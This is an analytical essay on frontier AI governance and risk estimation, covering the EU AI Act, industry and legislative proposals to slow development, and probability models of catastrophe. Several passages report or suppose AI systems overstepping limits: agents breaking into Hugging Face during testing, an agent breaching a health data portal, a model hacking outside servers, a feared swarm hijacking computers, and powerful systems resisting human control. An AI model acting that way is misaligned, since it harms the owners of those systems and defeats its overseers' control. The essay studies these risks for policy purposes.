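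### What have other governments and the UN set up?

In September, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. According to The Tribune, the signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They call for mandatory testing and outside review, and want companies to publish safety protocols and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body, modelled loosely on the IAEA, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

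The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain didn't sign the declaration, so the countries that did have little direct control over the leading developers. They do have markets, and some have parts of the supply chain, such as ASML, a Dutch company subject to EU law. They could use these as leverage, as the Montreal Protocol's members used trade, but the declaration doesn't commit them to do so.

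In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to assess the research each year without prescribing policy. The panel said the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. Such judgements can help governments agree on the facts, as scientific assessments did before and after the Montreal Protocol. However, the panel can't require a company to show it anything.

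The European Union has much stronger powers, though only over its own market. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means models trained using more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

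The EU AI Act can affect models sold outside Europe, because a developer may prefer to make one model that meets European rules rather than maintain two versions. But a company that finds the rules too costly can keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. It would also normally not cover an unreleased model that an American developer used only for its own research, because it mainly concerns models on the European market.

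In the United States, the White House has relied on a voluntary accord. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might still find a problem that a company's staff had missed or kept quiet about, and directors who ignored an auditor's written warning would find it hard to explain why after an accident.

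| Arrangement | Can it inspect? | Can it penalise? | Can it stop a deployment? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | No | Between the two governments |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No | No | No | The two countries' armed forces |
| "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" | No, but it proposes a UN body to verify compliance | No | No | 20 countries and the EU, as a declaration |
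| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | Worldwide, as advice |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, by fines | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | The EU market |
| White House accord | Only through auditors whom the companies agree to admit | No | No | The six companies that signed |

The November rule on rented chips reaches further abroad than the EU's Act, but it gives nobody the power to recall a dangerous model.

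Suppose that next spring a company in Texas is using an unreleased model for its own research, and the model starts breaking into outside servers. The European Commission would have no product to withdraw. The company's auditor could warn the board, but the board could ignore the warning. If one of the servers were in Shanghai, American officials might tell Beijing, but only if the company had told them and the two governments had agreed on what counts as an incident. If the servers were in Australia, where the government has already accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a health data portal, the channel between Washington and Beijing would not help. Only the company and the American authorities could switch the model off. If the company were in Hangzhou instead, only it and the Chinese authorities could do so, and Washington could do little more than ask.

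## Can governance wait until the technology has arrived?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted a limit on the AI it may build, and both could defend the delay by arguing that nobody yet knows what to limit. Writers on regulation call this difficulty the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

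Collingridge recalled that early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads. A government that followed its advice would have tarred the roads, but this would not have reduced exhaust fumes and might have encouraged people to drive faster. By the time fumes and crashes turned out to be the larger problems, people had already built their towns around the car.

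The European Union faced both sides of the dilemma with its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models had gone in just four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He contrasted this pace with the slowness of political institutions.

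Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough to justify regulating it early, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they proved wrong. On that advice, the time to act depends on what people can still undo. A hospital that discovers its diagnostic AI is missing tumours can switch it off the same day, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

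### Why might governments wait for effects to appear?

*AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for governing AI as its effects appear. They distinguish what a model can do from what people do with it. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, customers must adopt them, and organisations must rearrange their work. Factory owners took decades to profit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly in uses where mistakes can kill people.

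On this view, most of the danger arises when the technology is used, and societies already have ways to control use, such as professional licences, safety regulators and lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many copies went out and where the links lead, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

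*AGI Is Not a Milestone* (May 2025) argues that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. Everyone could see what an atomic bomb did on the day it went off, but a company could build a system that met somebody's definition of AGI and the economy might look much the same for years. A treaty or law that took effect when AGI arrived would therefore be tied to an event of little practical importance.

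Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning that governments prepare to absorb and correct harms of many kinds. Governments would collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers, hire technical staff and strengthen defences against hacking and disease. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands by licensing developers or restricting who can obtain models. They argue that non-proliferation would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society fragile if one of its few gatekeepers failed. Resilience would still be useful if their forecast turned out to be wrong. So they support some early governance but would postpone restrictions on development.

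Car safety rules came late and still worked, though many people died because of the delay. The United States required seat belts in new cars only from 1968, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Waiting to regulate AI would work only if the first serious disasters were small enough, and far enough apart, for governments to learn from them.

In a September 2025 guide to their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" did not mean harmless or predictable. They also argued that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug that an AI invents in an afternoon still has to go through clinical trials. Two months later, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone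 soon developed and deployed a much stronger form of AGI. They also agreed that a secret, very rapid improvement of AI inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for it.

The incidents of 2026 are a problem for the argument from slow adoption. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and use doesn't help much when a system does damage while its maker is still testing what it can do. Adoption can also be faster in AI research than in a hospital or a factory, because a developer can use a new model in its own work on the day it finishes training. But the July attack did little harm, and better isolation of test systems is the kind of ordinary remedy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

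### How fast could AI improve after it arrives?

The case for setting up governance before advanced AI arrives is strongest if there would be little time between its arrival and systems that nobody can restrain. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could shorten that time because each better model does research faster and so produces the next one sooner. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining research problems get harder.

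Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its ability doubles the speed of the work. The first doubling takes a year. If every later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, and each doubling takes a year. If each one needs less than twice as much, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until AI is 32 times as able | Time taken by the last doubling |
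| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 3 years | 4 months |
| 2 times | 5 years | 1 year |
| 3 times | 13 years | 5 years |

A parliament that took three years to pass a law would face a system about 32 times as capable as when it started in the first case, but only about four times in the last. The example leaves out experiments, which need chips and take time however clever the researcher is. If testing every new idea takes a month-long training run, faster thinking soon stops helping. The example also leaves out the people who still direct the work and who may slow it down, since a laboratory can't go much faster than its slowest necessary step.

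In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Both could be right, because a tool that makes researchers twice as productive speeds up their work once, and progress slows again if the problems then get harder faster than the tools improve. Amodei can also see what is happening inside a leading developer, which outsiders cannot, although he has an interest in people believing that his products are powerful.

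Cunningham and colleagues' finding supports the case for waiting, but it describes only the present. A small change in how hard the next improvements are, or in how much of the work people still do, could make the loop accelerate instead of fade. That change would show first inside the companies, so governments would need to measure it there.

### Which problems can people leave to later AI?

If AI does become much more capable after it arrives, it could help to govern itself, so perhaps people should leave the hard problems to it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought examine this idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They expect problems ranging from AI systems taking power and new weapons of mass destruction to the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources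 in space.

The example of a century compressed into a decade shows why institutions might struggle to keep up. At that speed, the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet bomb would shrink to about five months, and the 23 years between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a little over two years. AI could draft the treaty in minutes, but ministers would still have to understand it, trust each other and persuade their legislatures.

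MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to later AI advisers, which may solve them faster than anyone could today. This works for a problem that can still be solved when those advisers arrive. Working out how to divide the wealth from mining asteroids could probably wait, provided nobody claims the asteroids in the meantime.

Waiting for AI to help with governance doesn't work when the danger arrives before the help. If AI can design a pathogen a year before it can reliably protect people from one, a government that planned to ask AI for a defence would have no reliable protection for that year. Waiting also fails when the danger would compromise the AI's advice. A misaligned system can't be trusted to explain how to align it, and a general who has seized power with AI would decide which questions it may answer. Institutions that take years to build also need an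 early start, as do rules that a powerful group would block once it had something to lose.

The arguments for waiting are weaker where advanced AI itself is the source of the danger. People can leave many problems until the system can help with them, but in the meantime someone has to keep it under control and keep its owner subject to the law.

### Can developers slow down without stopping?

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI down enough for safety work to keep up. Besides self-improvement, he was worried about the attack on Hugging Face. He conceded that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is conjecture, but if he is right, there is very little time to govern by trial and error.

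Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them. Each company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access, as some banks do for their regulators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might forbid such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

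Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But if there is that much to learn from today's models, researchers could make use of a much longer halt, so his argument supports slowing down but gives no reason for developers to keep going.

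Amodei gives other reasons for opposing a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. Zvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would clarify whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

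The November essay turns the plan into an outline for a law that would cover only the leading companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
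- Every leading company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next generation for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed set thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing, but gives no values for the thresholds.

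Covering internal use closes a gap in laws that apply only when a company sells a model. The waiting period also directly targets the feedback loop. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, doubts that the waiting period would do much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he criticizes the version that Anthropic has adopted for itself, which lasts only 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the takeoff of self-improvement and a critical level of capability.

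Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. Under the law, six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But the company could keep using its previous model during each wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the company loses only half of the waiting time, so the law would delay the sixth generation by six to nine months, and Anthropic's rule would delay it by six weeks. Safety researchers could use the new model from the first day, so they would also progress faster than their colleagues during each wait.

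The difference between 14 days and 60 or more may show reluctance, but the coordination claim also predicts it, since only a law would make Anthropic's rivals wait too. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Anthropic has taken other steps, including delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

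Common Dreams collected objections from several critics. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Zvi reports that companies promised embedded evaluators full access but have not given it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

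Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models case by case. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approvals might only legitimize dangerous work. If they are right, a threshold can fail even if everyone follows the rules. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting thresholds low and extending the wait when test results are unclear, but this would also stop many harmless models.

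On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is aligned. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that people could still lose control of a perfectly aligned system. Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety measures grows and people's abilities improve.

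Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The main test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. This would give developers a reason to work on a particular safety problem before going further.

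The post presents these ideas as shared industry standards, which leaves open what would happen to a company that rejected them. OpenAI said that its own September pause in training had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. A company with no way to check its rivals would find that commitment hard to keep.

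### What would a ban change?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar don't want to leave AI companies to set their own limits. When they announced their bill in September, Sanders's office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if it became unsafe, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. OpenAI's pause later that month partly answers this criticism.

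The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the department could inspect models before release, refuse to approve them, and have dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

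The scope of the proposed ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would permanently prohibit advanced AI, not only systems far more capable than people, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers models already on sale. But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition, which includes only systems that exceed people across most domains. In both versions, the ban also covers any system able to disempower humanity.

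The pause could begin without anyone measuring how dangerous models are, because it doesn't depend on what any particular model can do. But when the pause ends, the new department would have to decide which models were safe enough to approve, and Westover and Sheffield's objection to Amodei's tests would apply to its tests too. The permanent ban has a similar problem, because people may not know that a system is superintelligent until somebody has built it.

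| Proposal | What triggers the limit? | Who enforces it? | Does it bind developers abroad? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, September | No fixed trigger; companies take the time each model needs | Evaluators check; companies and democratic governments set the limits | Only if their governments agree |
| Amodei, November | Training or internal use of a new frontier model, a large gain in capability, or a set threshold | Regulators with power to block training, use and release | No, but export controls and limits on remote access would slow Chinese developers |
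| Altman and Brockman | A series of capability thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests | Developers, through shared standards | Only those that adopt the standards |
| Sanders and Casar | The law's enactment for the pause; the definition of superintelligence for the ban | A new federal department, with criminal penalties | No, but the United States would seek agreements and use export controls |

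None of the four can bind a Chinese developer without Beijing's consent. If the bill passed tomorrow, the pause could use up the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. Zvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei supposes, especially because pushing the frontier forward is harder than following. If so, an American pause could last longer before it became dangerous, and diplomats would have more time to extend it.

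The bill is also the least likely of the proposals to take effect soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that he would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". Amodei's measures are weaker, but a company can adopt some of them without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that such voluntary measures may achieve little while rivals are free to continue.

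### Could states agree just before deployment?

Governments that can't agree on limits today might agree when advanced AI is close. Suppose one government has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy it within two years. The first government could accept this, as the United States accepted the Soviet bomb. It could threaten sanctions, sabotage or force, at the risk of war. Or it could negotiate with the rival over the terms for deploying the system.

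Such an agreement would need a safety condition that nobody deploys a system until its developer has shown that it is aligned. Most governments should accept this in principle, because none gains from losing control of its own AI. They would also have to agree on what the system may be used for. Medical research and clean energy would cause little disagreement, but research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons, and even instructing the system to prevent global catastrophes might involve spying on other countries' laboratories.

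The government with the system would then have to convince its rival that it would keep its word. The rival could inspect the training data, place monitors in the data centres or hold one of two keys needed to run the system. Holding a key would give the rival some protection after deployment, provided that the other government couldn't copy the system and run it elsewhere. The two governments could also build the system together, as countries built the International Space Station.

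Whether such a deal is easier to reach before or after the leader is known depends on what each side believes. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100. The winner of a race gets 90 and the loser 10, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which both get nothing. An agreement cuts this chance to 5%, so it is worth 95 in total, which the two sides can divide as they like. Each side will sign only if its share is at least what it expects to get from racing.

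| What the two sides believe | Least that A will accept | Least that B will accept | Can they share 95? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each has a 50% chance of winning | 40 | 40 | Yes, equally |
| Each thinks its own chance is 70% | 53 | 53 | No |
| Both know that A has a 90% chance | 66 | 14 | Yes, but A must get most of it |

The best argument for negotiating early is that when neither side knows who will win and both judge the odds fairly, an equal split insures each against defeat. But rivals in a race often overrate themselves, and two overconfident governments may find no deal that both accept. Evidence that one is clearly ahead would correct that overconfidence. It would also let the parties discuss and test a particular system instead of arguing about what AI might become.

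The bargain is unequal. The weaker state might reject 14 on principle, or doubt that it would ever receive it, because the leader could break its promise once its system was running. The leader's own public might ask why it should share anything. If the leader is certain that it will win and that its system is perfectly safe, it expects 90 from racing and has little reason to offer more than 5.

A late agreement would also have to take effect before the system is released. If the leading company can already use its system for research, the feedback loop may be running while diplomats are still negotiating over how the system can be used. The last safe time to sign could therefore be before the company starts using the system internally, or even before it starts the training run.

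Scher and colleagues expect the remote checks on chips to take at least three years to develop and install, so two years' notice would not be enough even for those. Governments could wait to decide how to divide the benefits until they knew more about the system and who was likely to build it first. But they would have to start work on the inspections, the shared keys and the tests years earlier, before either side knew which of them would need the protection.

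## How much of the risk and of the disagreement does each uncertainty explain?

Inspections, shared keys and tests would lower the risk only if other developers' systems are part of the danger. They would add little if a safe leading developer could protect everybody without these measures. A short calculation can compare arrival, alignment and coordination on one scale. Its inputs are invented, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

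### How do the uncertainties combine?

Let R be the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI by some date. It depends on four other chances:

- A, that somebody builds advanced AI by that date
- T, that the leading developer's system is safe
- C, that common limits bind everyone else who could build one
- d, that a safe leader can protect the world if those limits don't exist

The calculation is:

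R = A × [1 − T × (C + (1 − C) × d)]

The formula assumes that once advanced AI arrives, catastrophe follows unless the leader's system is safe and either the limits or the leader's protection holds back everyone else. This overstates the risk from rivals, because a rival without limits might still be careful or lucky, as the earlier calculation for several developers allowed. The formula also leaves out the wars and coups that people could carry out with aligned systems, which makes the risk look lower than it is.

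Suppose A is 0.9, T is 0.7 and C is 0.4. R is then 65% if a safe leader can't protect anyone else (d = 0), 46% if it has an even chance of protecting them (d = 0.5), and 27% if it is sure to protect them (d = 1).

At d = 1, the part in round brackets equals 1 whatever the value of C, so the formula becomes A × (1 − T) and coordination has no effect on R. This is the technical-success claim. At d = 0, the formula becomes A × (1 − T × C), and R is still 54% even if the leader's system is certain to be safe. Advocates of coordination have something like this case in mind.

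To compare the uncertainties, imagine that somebody could learn the answer to one of them in advance. With d = 0, there is a 40% chance of learning that limits will bind everyone else, which would lower R from 65% to 27%, and a 60% chance of learning that they won't, which would raise it to 90%. On average, the answer would move R by 30 percentage points. The same calculation for the other uncertainties gives:

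| Somebody learns whether | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI will arrive | 13 points | 9 points | 5 points |
| The leader's system will be safe | 15 points | 26 points | 38 points |
| Limits will bind everyone else | 30 points | 15 points | 0 points |

With these inputs, the dispute between the technical-success claim and the coordination claim is mostly about the value of d. The right side of the table fits the views of people who expect long leads and strong defences, and the left side fits the views of people who expect short leads and easy attacks.

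Arrival never ranks first in the table, but only because A is already close to certain. In the earlier expert forecasts, the chance of AGI by 2050 was roughly 40%. With A at 0.4 and d at 0.5, learning whether advanced AI will arrive would change R by 24 points on average, compared with 12 for the leader's safety and 7 for the limits. So two people could agree on every input and still disagree about which uncertainty is largest if one is asking about 2050 and the other about 2100.

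### Why does changing one term change the others?

Multiplying T by C treats them as independent. If they are linked, R changes a lot. With d = 0 and the same individual chances as before, R would be 54% if common limits took hold only in worlds where the leader's system was safe, and 81% if common limits and a safe system coincided as rarely as possible.

If developers could align AI without giving up much, technical success and coordination would be more likely to occur together, since rivals would have less reason to reject a rule requiring alignment. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes how technical success could instead make coordination less likely. In its scenario, a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster that might have led to a ban, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets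 past the technology and destroys humanity.

The strength of this effect is hard to judge because accidents don't reliably lead to bans. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and car crashes kill more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting devices. They suggest that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use an accident or a near miss to win support for one, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

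The date of arrival also affects the chance of alignment. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It guesses that each further year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point, so a ten-year delay would cut it from 50% to about 40%. The essay calls both guesses very uncertain.

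Delay also carries risk, because an aligned superintelligence might protect people from other dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates the essay uses, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Waiting a year adds almost nothing to either risk. The better argument for hurrying is that synthetic biology or nanotechnology might become dangerous first. Hurrying makes sense on the essay's figures only if such dangers add more than about one percentage point of risk per year.

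Weak coordination can lower T as well as C, because T is meant to describe the leader's safety, and a careless developer may win the race.

Finally, a ban that bound everyone would both raise C and lower A, so anyone using the formula could count its benefit twice. One remedy is to estimate each chance assuming the earlier steps have happened. C would then be the chance of common limits in a world where advanced AI has arrived and the leader's system is safe, which may be quite different from the chance in general.

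### In what ways might humanity survive?

Cappelen and colleagues use that remedy in a different calculation. They start with an argument whose two premises are that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then look for ways either premise could fail over the next few thousand years. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. If AI governed the world but left people a good deal of personal freedom, that would count as survival.

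They find four main "survival stories", and they raise objections to each.

**Technical barriers.** Researchers might never work out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But the paper argues that AI could speed up its own improvement, and that it might not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems with roughly human ability could control much of the economy and many weapons. Language models may run out of data or need a new design, but according to the paper, these problems matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

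Governments might ban research that makes AI more capable. They would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. The ban would also have to last. The paper discusses airships, which people gave up after the Hindenburg disaster, and the effect of nuclear accidents on reactor building, but neither example shows that restraint can last a thousand years.

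**Alignment.** A powerful AI might have no reason to destroy people, even if it didn't care about them. But if an AI cared only about space travel and left Earth, its developers would build another that stayed and was useful to them. Useful systems would then compete with people for resources and might resist human control.

**Oversight.** People might detect and disable every dangerous system, whatever its goals. The paper's objection is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure in 1,000 years would be 63%.

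The last objection assumes that the annual risk doesn't fall quickly enough to keep the total risk low. If the risk were 5% in the first century and then halved every century, the total would stay just under 10% forever. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI could help make AI safer, but they expect new abilities to outpace the safeguards from time to time, though how often this would happen is a guess.

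They treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To estimate the total risk, they multiply the chance that technical barriers fail by the chance that a ban fails if technical barriers have failed, and so on for the other two layers. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the total risk is 6.25%. At 10% it is 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. Moderate disagreements about each layer therefore produce very large differences in the total risk.

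Cappelen and colleagues don't adopt any of these sets of numbers. They claim only that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident in particular layers. If technical barriers and a ban together have an 80% chance of working, alignment and oversight must together succeed in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%.

The paper also imagines an "alignment fan", whose estimates give a total risk of 22%, and a "cultural plateau fan", who puts more hope in a ban and arrives at 48%. Removing one layer at a time shows how much each person relies on it:

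| Layer removed | Risk for the alignment fan | Risk for the cultural plateau fan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 48% |
| Technical barriers | 24% | 50% |
| A ban | 27% | 68% |
| Alignment | 43% | 60% |
| Oversight | 36% | 53% |

Neither person's estimate of the risk would rise much if technical barriers were certain to fail, because neither expected them to work. The alignment fan relies most on alignment, but this doesn't support the technical-success claim, because the paper's alignment story requires that no extremely powerful system destroys humanity, whoever built it. Somebody who expects the leading developer to succeed at alignment and its rivals to fail would have to give the alignment layer a low chance of working. Coordination therefore matters to that layer as well as to the ban.

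### Would certainty about arrival change the estimate much?

An older and better-known calculation, in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (drafted in 2021), also breaks the risk into steps. Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows what the total would be if one premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

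| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total risk if the premise were certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 8% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 6% |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that people still want to deploy | 40% | 13% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 8% |
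| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% | 13% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. If advanced AI were certain to be possible, the total would rise to only about 8%. If it were certain either that alignment is hard or that people would fail to contain the damage, the total would rise to about 13%. The difference arises because Carlsmith gave the first premise a 65% chance and each of the other two 40%, so certainty about the first adds less. Arrival still matters as a necessary condition, since the risk would be zero if advanced AI were impossible.

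The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10% by May 2022, before ChatGPT came out and long before the incidents of 2026. Multiplying six probabilities can also give too low a total if people forget that the premises are linked. For example, someone who learns that alignment is very hard should also expect more power-seeking by deployed systems.

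The question of when AI arrives may matter less than people expect. One forecaster on an internet forum estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe for different arrival dates:

| AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

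The total risk is about 50%. Moving the arrival of advanced AI from before 2025 to after 2060 lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, and learning the arrival date would usually change the estimate by 10 points or less.

The forecaster also divided the 50% chance that things go well. Ten of the 50 percentage points are for worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Another 20 are for worlds where researchers solve it through hard technical work without much help from governance. In the last 20, researchers solve it with strong help from coordination, which slows AI down and gives them time to study systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous. If coordination failed in those worlds and nothing replaced it, the risk would rise from 50% to 70%.

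On these figures, losing coordination could raise the risk by as much as it varies across the whole range of arrival dates. But coordination helps in this forecast mainly by giving alignment researchers more time, and all the good outcomes depend on their success. The figures are one forecaster's rough guesses, and the forecaster thought delay could even make coordination harder if the companies leading by then cared less about safety.

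### Does arrival explain why people disagree?

An uncertainty can contribute a lot to the risk without causing any disagreement. If everyone gave common limits a 40% chance, coordination would explain none of their disagreement, but in the first calculation, with d = 0, learning whether there would be common limits could still move the risk from 65% to 27% or 90%. Studies of disagreement can therefore show whether people differ because they expect different things to happen, but not which uncertainty matters most to the outcome.

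The most detailed study is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They ran it for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it might. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI.

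The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

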